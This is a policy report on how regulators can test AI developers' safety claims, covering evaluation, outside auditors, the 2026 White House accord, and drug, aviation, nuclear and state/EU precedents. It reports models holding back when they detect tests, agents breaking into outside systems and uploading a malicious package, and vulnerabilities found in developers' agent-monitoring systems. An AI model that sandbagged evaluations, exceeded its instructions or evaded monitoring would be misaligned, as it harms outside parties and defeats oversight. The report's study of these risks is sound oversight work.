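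The possibility that a model detects a test and holds back weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that writes a working cyberattack in a test is able to write one, unless it cheated or the testers made a mistake, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or be holding back. Regulators and judges can therefore give a developer's alarming results more weight than its reassuring ones, and should ask what the developer did to find out whether the model detected that it was being tested.

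Models can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test, which is what happened at Anthropic in 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into systems outside the company. The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By early August, OpenAI had published details of how the agents coordinated (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). METR later carried out a short independent investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

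Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it classed the behaviour as misaligned.

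The clearest error in the Anthropic cases was the assumption that the tests were isolated from the outside world. The people running the tests believed this and told the models so. A regulator reading a report on the tests would have had no reason to doubt it either, since readers usually take a test's isolation on trust. The full design of each test, including its tools, which the DeepMind reviewers requested, would have given an outsider at least a chance of noticing the outside connection.

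Claims that a model had behaved well in earlier tests were incomplete rather than false. The results may have been accurate, but the tests did not cover how the model behaves when it thinks nothing it does is real. None of these incidents tested claims about biological weapons, so those claims are unaffected.

OpenAI's case raises doubts about the company's candour as well as its testing. On September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If so, people inside the company had evidence that outsiders needed but did not get. Published safety claims usually omit employees' objections to the company's conclusions, so regulators would do well to ask for them.

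The disclosures count in the developers' favour. Anthropic had a commercial interest in calling the break-ins only a configuration error, but it said that its models had behaved badly, and a statement is more credible when it hurts the person making it. The same reasoning gives less support to the reassuring finding that the models in these four cases had not tried to conceal anything. That finding came from the company's own investigation and did not cover a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

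A company also cannot disclose what it has not noticed. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access*, observed that from late August new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two. The coverage he links to includes two cases in which OpenAI's agents acted on the open internet without the company's knowledge. Even an honest developer would have missed those cases, which is a reason to have someone else check.

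### What METR can see and what it can publish

A frontier developer usually invites its outside evaluators and sets the terms. For its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR read drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. This probably improved the report, but it also made METR partly a contributor to the document it was judging.

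For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over what it wrote.

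Closer access has revealed problems that nobody could have found in a published document. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and reported new vulnerabilities there in October. Although the March exercise took place at Anthropic, it was a warning, four months before the OpenAI hacking, that developers' systems for monitoring their own agents had weaknesses.

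On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to the way bank regulators station examiners inside large banks.

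METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require redactions in categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

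Three weeks later, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much a developer with a redaction right can remove. In it, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

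That warning matters a lot because when evidence is open to interpretation, a reader who can't see it has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty. An agency that based a decision on the public version would be deferring to METR instead of Anthropic, which may be an improvement. But a regulator with the legal power to see the unredacted version should use that power.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who knew only that METR agreed about the risk would miss the disagreement about the threshold, which matters because a safety framework depends on its thresholds.

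Developers do have a case for limiting what they share with evaluators. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has argued that besides access, evaluators need the right expertise and methods consistent enough for others to compare their results, EconoTimes reports. She added that a weaker model with better software around it may outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests only the model may miss this, which was also one of the complaints about Google DeepMind's safety case.

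### The White House accord

Anthropic chose to bring in METR, and other developers have now promised to hire auditors too. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for four layers of protection, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists as technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", and the text leaves room for later laws.

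The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a set that it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

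These commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no date by which auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined a single model. Each company also writes its own standards, which are due in January. An auditor can catch a company breaking those standards but will not necessarily object that they are too weak, and Stelling and colleagues found many weaknesses in the frameworks that companies had written for themselves. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Until then, public criticism will be the main pressure on a company that hires a lenient auditor.

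### Whether an evaluator chosen by the developer can be independent

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei had proposed the arrangement but before it began. Gyges cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic had thousands. Anthropic can also ask METR to leave, whereas a bank examiner works for the government.

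METR's funding is harder to assess. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Gyges thinks these tokens are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation from which METR split off, and it funded a RAND Corporation programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so the RAND grant would be a modest share of its support.

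Gyges says METR cannot fill the role of auditor, a role METR has not always wanted. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to come close to meeting the first condition, but its team is harder to call operationally independent when it works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices.

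Other industries offer better evidence on how much this sort of dependence matters. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it too began charging issuers and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where it had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

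*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. These factories then polluted less.

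Neither study is about AI, and a pollution reading is far easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a model might deceive its developer. But both show that qualified professionals with reputations to protect can still favor whoever hires them. METR has less incentive to do this because Anthropic pays it no fee, but it still has a reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic if it wants to keep its access.

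METR's record so far is encouraging. It has publicly reported vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, expressed doubts about a threshold, and disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. But none of these findings required Anthropic to stop doing anything expensive, and METR agreed with the company that the overall risk was low. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a model worth billions of dollars was too dangerous to release.

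Under the accord, each company will choose its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. An audit firm that expects to be paid will have an incentive to please its client, which METR avoids. Regulators should give these auditors' reports less weight than METR's unless their contracts prevent the company from dismissing them for an unwelcome finding or blocking its publication.

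Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 ways for governments to support evaluators who work inside AI developers, according to EconoTimes. The proposal is meant to cover who pays the evaluators, what they can see and how they stay independent. The Gujarat experiment suggests that it should include a public body that assigns the evaluators, pays them from a common fund and rechecks a sample of their work. The body's reviewers would need much the same access to the models as the evaluators had.

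## How drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators test a company's safety claims

Companies that make drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors do most of their own product testing, and government agencies have spent decades working out how far to believe them. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) scored American federal agencies on features that an AI regulator would probably need, such as expertise and the use of risk assessments. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) all ranked in the top 5 per cent, though the ranking was only a guide to which agencies deserve study. British nuclear regulators use a different method from the NRC, and theirs is the closest model for AI safety cases.

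| | Drugs (United States) | Aircraft (United States) | Nuclear power (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company submits | Full trial reports, with data on each patient | Analyses and test results for each safety rule | A safety case for the plant |
| What the regulator checks itself | The main analyses, and records at some trial sites | The matters it keeps for itself; company employees check the rest on its behalf | A sample of the case, chosen by risk |
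| What the company must prove | That the drug is safe and works | That the design meets every rule | That risks are as low as reasonably practicable |
| What happens after approval | Further studies, reports of side effects, possible withdrawal | Inspections, compulsory repairs, possible grounding | Inspections, operating limits, a full review every ten years |

### Drugs: redoing the company's analysis

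Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it, and the company must give the FDA full reports of its investigations. The company pays for and runs the trials, but before testing a drug on people it must register the drug and file a protocol with the FDA that includes how it will analyse the results. FDA reviewers often reanalyse the raw data using the methods in that protocol, according to *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* (2004). They can therefore tell if a company has searched its results afterwards for a more flattering comparison.

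The Code of Federal Regulations requires the application to include data on each patient in each study, unless the FDA agrees in advance that it does not need them. If a patient died during a study or left it because of a harmful reaction, the company normally has to send that patient's individual form as well, even if it believes the drug was not to blame. These records let FDA staff check the company's calculations and question its choices. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a page from the FDA's handbook, gives the example of a reviewer who disagrees about which patients should count and reanalyzes the drug's effectiveness using a different group.

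The same check could change the result of the bioweapon report. Suppose 115 volunteers used the model, and the developer left out 15 of them for breaking the rules by combining it with other software. Of the remaining 100, 30 solved their problem, which gives the published figure of 30 per cent. But if 12 of the 15 had also succeeded, the rate for everyone who used the model would be 42 out of 115, or about 37 per cent, and the gap over the other group would be just above the developer's ten-point threshold. A real attacker could use other software, so a regulator might well decide that those 15 people should count. If it had only the two percentages, it would not know that anyone had been left out.

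Reanalysis will not reveal that data were false when first recorded, so the FDA also inspects trial sites. At a workshop described in the Institute of Medicine's *FDA Regulatory Review* (1999), officials said that reviewers often spent at least half their time on an application assessing whether its data were valid. Inspectors compared the application with original records, mostly at the sites with the greatest influence on the result. In 1997 they found major violations at about 3 per cent of the American sites they visited and lesser problems at 56 per cent. The officials also described six researchers who had committed serious misconduct, one of whom had worked on 91 applications for 47 companies. No company that used these researchers had reported them to the FDA.

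The company also has the burden of proof. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse an application because there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe, without having to show that it is dangerous. If an AI regulator had the same power, the developer in the example would gain nothing by withholding its test problems, because the regulator could block the model for that reason alone.

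European regulators have traditionally relied more on companies' own analyses. *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* reports that in 2012 companies sent the European Medicines Agency (EMA) mostly text, with overall results from their own statistical analysis. Since September 2022, the EMA has been running a pilot in which companies volunteer their patient data, and regulators or a contractor repeat existing analyses and run new ones. EMA's *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025) explains that the company has no say in advance over which analyses are run, but sees the method and results and can respond.

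The agency could already demand patient data before the pilot, so it lacked practice and staff more than legal power. After the first five applications, EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* reported that 83 per cent of surveyed participants found the data useful, especially for complicated or contentious drugs. European regulators also needed more statistical programmers and biostatisticians. By December 2025 the agency had selected only 13 applications for the pilot, according to EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026). A planned reform would require the data with every application for a new drug, but Psarelli (2025), in *Follow-up on the clinical study data pilot*, did not expect the new law to take effect before 2028.

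It is hard to say how many bad decisions reanalysis prevents. The EMA found that it had agreed with the FDA on more than 90 per cent of 107 applications between 2014 and 2016, even though it did not routinely have the patient data. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* reports that outside researchers reanalysed a few of the trials behind European approvals and mostly reached the same conclusions as the companies. Companies' analyses therefore seem to be right most of the time, but the companies behind those 107 applications were also applying to the FDA and knew that it might redo their work. European patients may have benefited from those American checks, and an AI developer that expects nobody to check its work has less reason to be careful.

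An agency can also have excellent data and still make a doubtful decision. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Biogen had stopped both of its main trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, and later analyses gave inconsistent results. The FDA relied on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients want. Aduhelm reduced a brain protein called amyloid, and the FDA accepted this as a sign that the drug would probably help. The EMA did not accept this and rejected the drug. The OIG, the internal watchdog of the American health department, later reviewed 24 drugs that the FDA had approved by the same accelerated route. It had concerns about three, which the FDA had approved despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers.

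The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, for which companies had made 85 commitments to do further studies. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26. An AI regulator should therefore be wary of allowing a release in exchange for a promise of more testing later.

AI developers could adopt much of the FDA's method now. They could file the plan for a test before running it and give the regulator every volunteer's score, including the scores of people they left out of the analysis. Even a perfect reanalysis of those scores would establish only how people did on the test. Scores on the bioweapon report's problems are a surrogate endpoint, like amyloid levels in the Aduhelm trials. Drug researchers can find out whether a surrogate predicts patients' outcomes by following them for long enough.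 Nobody can run a trial in which volunteers try to make a real weapon, and there have been far too few attacks to show how test scores relate to them.

### Aircraft: lending the regulator's authority to Boeing

The FAA relies on companies for decisions as well as data. Under Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a manufacturer's employees decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the safety rules. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The agency's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing everything itself would take about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion.

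The FAA decides which questions to review itself. To choose well, it has to know which parts of the design are new and dangerous, and it learns that mostly from the manufacturer. The system failed at this step with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. In the early design, MCAS could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees and needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and let it activate using one sensor. Boeing had described MCAS as a change to an existing system, and important FAA officials did not learn how powerful it had become. The agency left much of the assessment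 to Boeing's delegated employees.

In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that one sensor caused MCAS to repeatedly force down the noses of two MAX aircraft. Both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's tests of how pilots would respond if MCAS activated wrongly, because they left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off in the cockpit.

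The House transport committee found in September 2020 that Boeing had also had a warning from a 2012 simulator session, in which one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the session, but nobody told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegated employees who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

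The FAA then made its own serious mistake. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but it let the MAX keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work on airliners and bars managers from interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA cannot delegate a decision on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. But the employees who do the delegated work still work for the manufacturer. In February 2024 an expert panel set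 up under the Act found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them, but that managers could still affect their pay and risk of being laid off.

The FAA still delegates some safety approvals to Boeing despite these failures. It took back the final approval of each new MAX in 2019, but began sharing it with Boeing again in September 2025, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. A few months earlier, it had renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years. The FAA has also used a milder sanction than grounding. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024 because workers had not put back four bolts, the agency limited how many of the aircraft Boeing could build each month.

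The internal safety teams that AI developers promised under the White House accord will be in much the same position as Boeing's delegated employees, except that no agency approves their members or protects them from their managers. A regulator should have the power to do both before it relies on such a team. It should also be able to speak to team members without the company present, since Boeing's employees knew things that the FAA never learned.

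The other lesson from MCAS is that approval should cover a particular version of a product, and the company should have to report any important change. This is harder to apply to AI because a developer can alter a model's instructions, tools or safeguards in an afternoon, while an airliner's design changes slowly after approval. A regulator could not review every change to a model, but it could name a few that always require a new assessment, such as giving the model internet access or removing a safeguard that the safety case depends on.

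### Nuclear power: sampling the operator's case

In Britain, a nuclear operator writes its own safety case and remains responsible for it. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examine a sample of the case and reach their own judgement. They concentrate on places where a failure would do the most harm or where the design is unusual, and trace each claim back to the calculations and test records that are supposed to support it. They can commission an independent analysis, and if they find poor work they look further.

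The inspectors do not choose claims at random, because a random sample can easily miss a lone mistake. Suppose a safety case makes 200 claims and an inspector has time to check 20. If ten of the claims are unsound, a random sample has about a two in three chance of including at least one of them. If only one is unsound, the chance is one in ten. Random sampling is therefore a good way to detect a careless company, but an inspector needs to know where to look to find the single mistake that could destroy a reactor.

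A British nuclear operator has to show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prosecutes it for failing to do so, safety law generally requires the operator to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

A safety case can also stop being valid while the plant is running. The case for one reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland allowed for up to 350 cracks in its graphite core. Inspections in 2018 found more, so the reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when the ONR accepted a new case for about six months of operation. The DeepMind reviewers wanted AI developers to name the changes that would end a safety case early. The crack limit did this for the reactor, and the operator could not keep it running merely by promising to investigate.

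The American system gives companies less freedom to choose their own argument. The NRC sets detailed design criteria. Its staff follow a published plan to review the applicant's safety analysis, run some of the calculations on their own software, and write a separate evaluation. If someone contests the licence at a hearing, the applicant has the burden of proof. Once a plant is operating, NRC inspectors work there full time.

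Buhl and colleagues compare fixed rules with safety cases. Outsiders can check compliance with fixed rules more easily, and a regulator can enforce them more consistently. But rules go out of date, and companies have little reason to do more than the rules require. A safety case makes the company, which usually knows most about the product, responsible for finding good safety measures. It also relies more on the regulator's judgment, so an inadequate case may pass and the regulator has more room for favouritism. Buhl and colleagues think the conditions favouring safety cases probably hold for frontier AI, mainly because nobody can yet write precise rules that would reliably make a model safe.

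An AI regulator with a small staff could check a sample of a developer's safety claims. In the bioweapon case, it might skip the arithmetic and check only whether the volunteers got as much out of the model as a determined attacker would. But nuclear inspectors can use decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and most reactors resemble others that have run for years. An AI inspector would have much less evidence for deciding which claims to check, and might easily choose the wrong ones.

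### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is worth little if everyone involved assumes that someone else has checked it. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

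The British government asked a senior barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably escaped and caught fire on a very hot pipe, a danger the safety case should have identified. The safety case was full of errors. The people working on it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the task as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The defence ministry's project team did not supervise the work properly, and QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, approved it without reading BAE Systems' reports.

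Each of these organisations had reason to think that another was dealing with the technical questions, as in the chain of executives that troubled Barrett and colleagues. But some problems with the Nimrod case could be spotted without engineering knowledge. Anyone who read the list of hazards could have counted those still open. An AI regulator could check for open entries in the hazard log that the DeepMind reviewers asked for, and refuse to consider a safety case until the developer had explained each one.

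A long record of safe use is also weaker evidence of safety for a frontier model than it was for the Nimrod, where it was already misleading. Millions of people may have used a model without disaster, but a new version can have abilities that the old one lacked.

### Whether an FDA for AI would work

Several American proposals would put frontier models through something like the FDA's process, which Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation. A company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. The testing requirement and the regulator's power to refuse make each other more effective. Companies run more tests than they otherwise would because the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and they follow its methods because it can refuse the product. A drug company also wants to stay on good terms with the FDA because its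 future profits depend on drugs it has not yet submitted. AI developers would have the same incentive, perhaps a stronger one, because they release new models so often.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for such a system exist yet. A regulator can define a drug by its molecule and pool data from thousands of patients who took it. When people retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, it is unclear when it becomes a new product or whether old test results still apply. The FDA also has a good idea of which harms to look for. For example, researchers have spent decades studying how drugs damage the liver and can estimate how often it happens. With AI, some of the most serious possible harms have never occurred, and nobody knows how to assign them a probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare the testing of AI models to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the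 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Another difficulty is that an AI model can do harm before its release. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but thieves can steal an unreleased model, or its developer can use it internally. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need approval for some kinds of development, such as a large training run. That question became more pressing in 2026, when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems while the company was testing them. A regulator that waited for an application to release a model would have been too late to prevent this.

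They consider two obstacles the most serious. The first is enforcement, because a regulator may not know that a company is training a model or what tests it has run. This looks manageable while training a frontier model requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide, but it could become harder if companies found cheaper training methods or moved abroad. The second, which they think may matter most, is the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. If anything, this problem has worsened since 2024, because models now detect more often that they are being tested.

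The statistical problem is less serious for some safety claims than for others. A developer might claim that its safeguards block at least 999 out of 1,000 requests for help with a weapon. If a regulator tried 3,000 such requests and none got through, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the claim was true for requests of that kind. The test would not cover methods of attack the regulator had not thought of, but it is much closer to a drug trial than to an estimate of the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A regulator could begin by requiring approval for claims that it can test in this way.

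Carpenter and Ezell do not think the obstacles are permanent. The federal Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them before they went on sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as statistics and the science of drug trials improved. Europe began with weaker standards than the United States and later moved towards the American ones. AI regulators might likewise learn from lighter rules, such as requirements to register models and report incidents.

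Drug regulators often learned from disasters. More than 100 Americans died in 1937 after taking a medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and the next year Congress required a safety review before drugs could be sold. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that regulators may not be able to learn this way from the worst AI risks, because a sufficiently severe event could be hard to recover from. They suggest that governments may need to regulate those risks more strictly from the start, even though the tests that would support such regulation are still poor.

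## What AI laws and federal practice let authorities demand or presume

American law has no real counterpart to the regulator in the bioweapon example, which can block a model's release. No federal statute requires a developer to get approval for a new model. Several states demand documents, the European Union can demand documents and test the model, and the US federal government tests models whose developers agree. In June 2026 the federal government also used an export-control law to force a developer to switch off two models.

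### What developers must tell the states and the EU

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who checks the developer's work | State officials, who read reports | A dedicated state office, which reads reports | An independent auditor hired by the developer | The European Commission, which can test the model |
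| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Most of the duties in California's law fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA database of AI laws, they must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model they must summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage,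 in a single incident. A model could do so, for example, by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

The bioweapon report would probably meet these requirements, because it describes an assessment and gives the result. The developer's framework would have to explain its approach to setting thresholds, but SB 53 does not require a good reason for choosing ten points. It also does not give any state office the power to test the model or demand the test problems. A developer may black out trade secrets and dangerous details in its published documents, as long as it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. The Attorney General might obtain that version in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect the company.

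SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

How much this exception protects a developer depends on why its claim was wrong. If the developer in the example had dropped 15 successful volunteers to get below its threshold, it could hardly say it acted in good faith. If it ran a mediocre test of a kind other companies use, and believed the result, the exception would probably protect it even if the model turned out to be dangerous. A regulator can therefore treat a statement made under SB 53 as somewhat better evidence that the developer is not lying, but not as evidence that its test was any good.

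Late amendments to SB 53 added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which also applies when a large developer breaks its own framework. As the SaferAI scores suggested, a developer can reduce the risk of breaking its framework by writing a vague one.

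The duty to report incidents is also narrower than it sounds. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests probably met neither condition, since nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt at concealment. Axios reported in *Scoop* (September 2026) that the state laws did not capture what happened at Hugging Face either. The reports developers file are exempt from California's public records law, and the public gets only anonymised annual totals.

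The best evidence SB 53 produces may come from the employees it protects. If staff who assess safety risks tell the Attorney General that their developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Officials may therefore hear internal objections that system cards leave out, although late amendments removed contractors from the protection.

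New York's law largely copies California's. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same ban on false statements and the same exception. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. Both states require regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally. Developers may choose their own schedule in California, while in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to it. Large developers in New York will pay assessments to cover the costs of administering the law, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. New York also cut its penalties before the law took effect. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison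 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and a redacted version of the report must be published within 30 days. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley describes this as a move from self-reporting to verification.

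The audit will check the developer only against the developer's own framework. An auditor could confirm that the four in the bioweapon report is below the limit of ten, and pass the company without asking whether ten was a sensible limit. The developer also chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and an audit firm will still want to be hired again despite the ban on financial interests.

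The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving officials a drug regulator's powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model above its computing threshold poses "systemic risk" unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

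If a developer sent the Commission the bioweapon report without its test problems, the Commission could therefore formally request them. It could fine the developer for refusing, or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer, up to a maximum of $300 million for the company with $10 billion in revenue. But even in Europe the developer does not need permission to release the model, so millions of people might be using it while the Commission was still asking questions.

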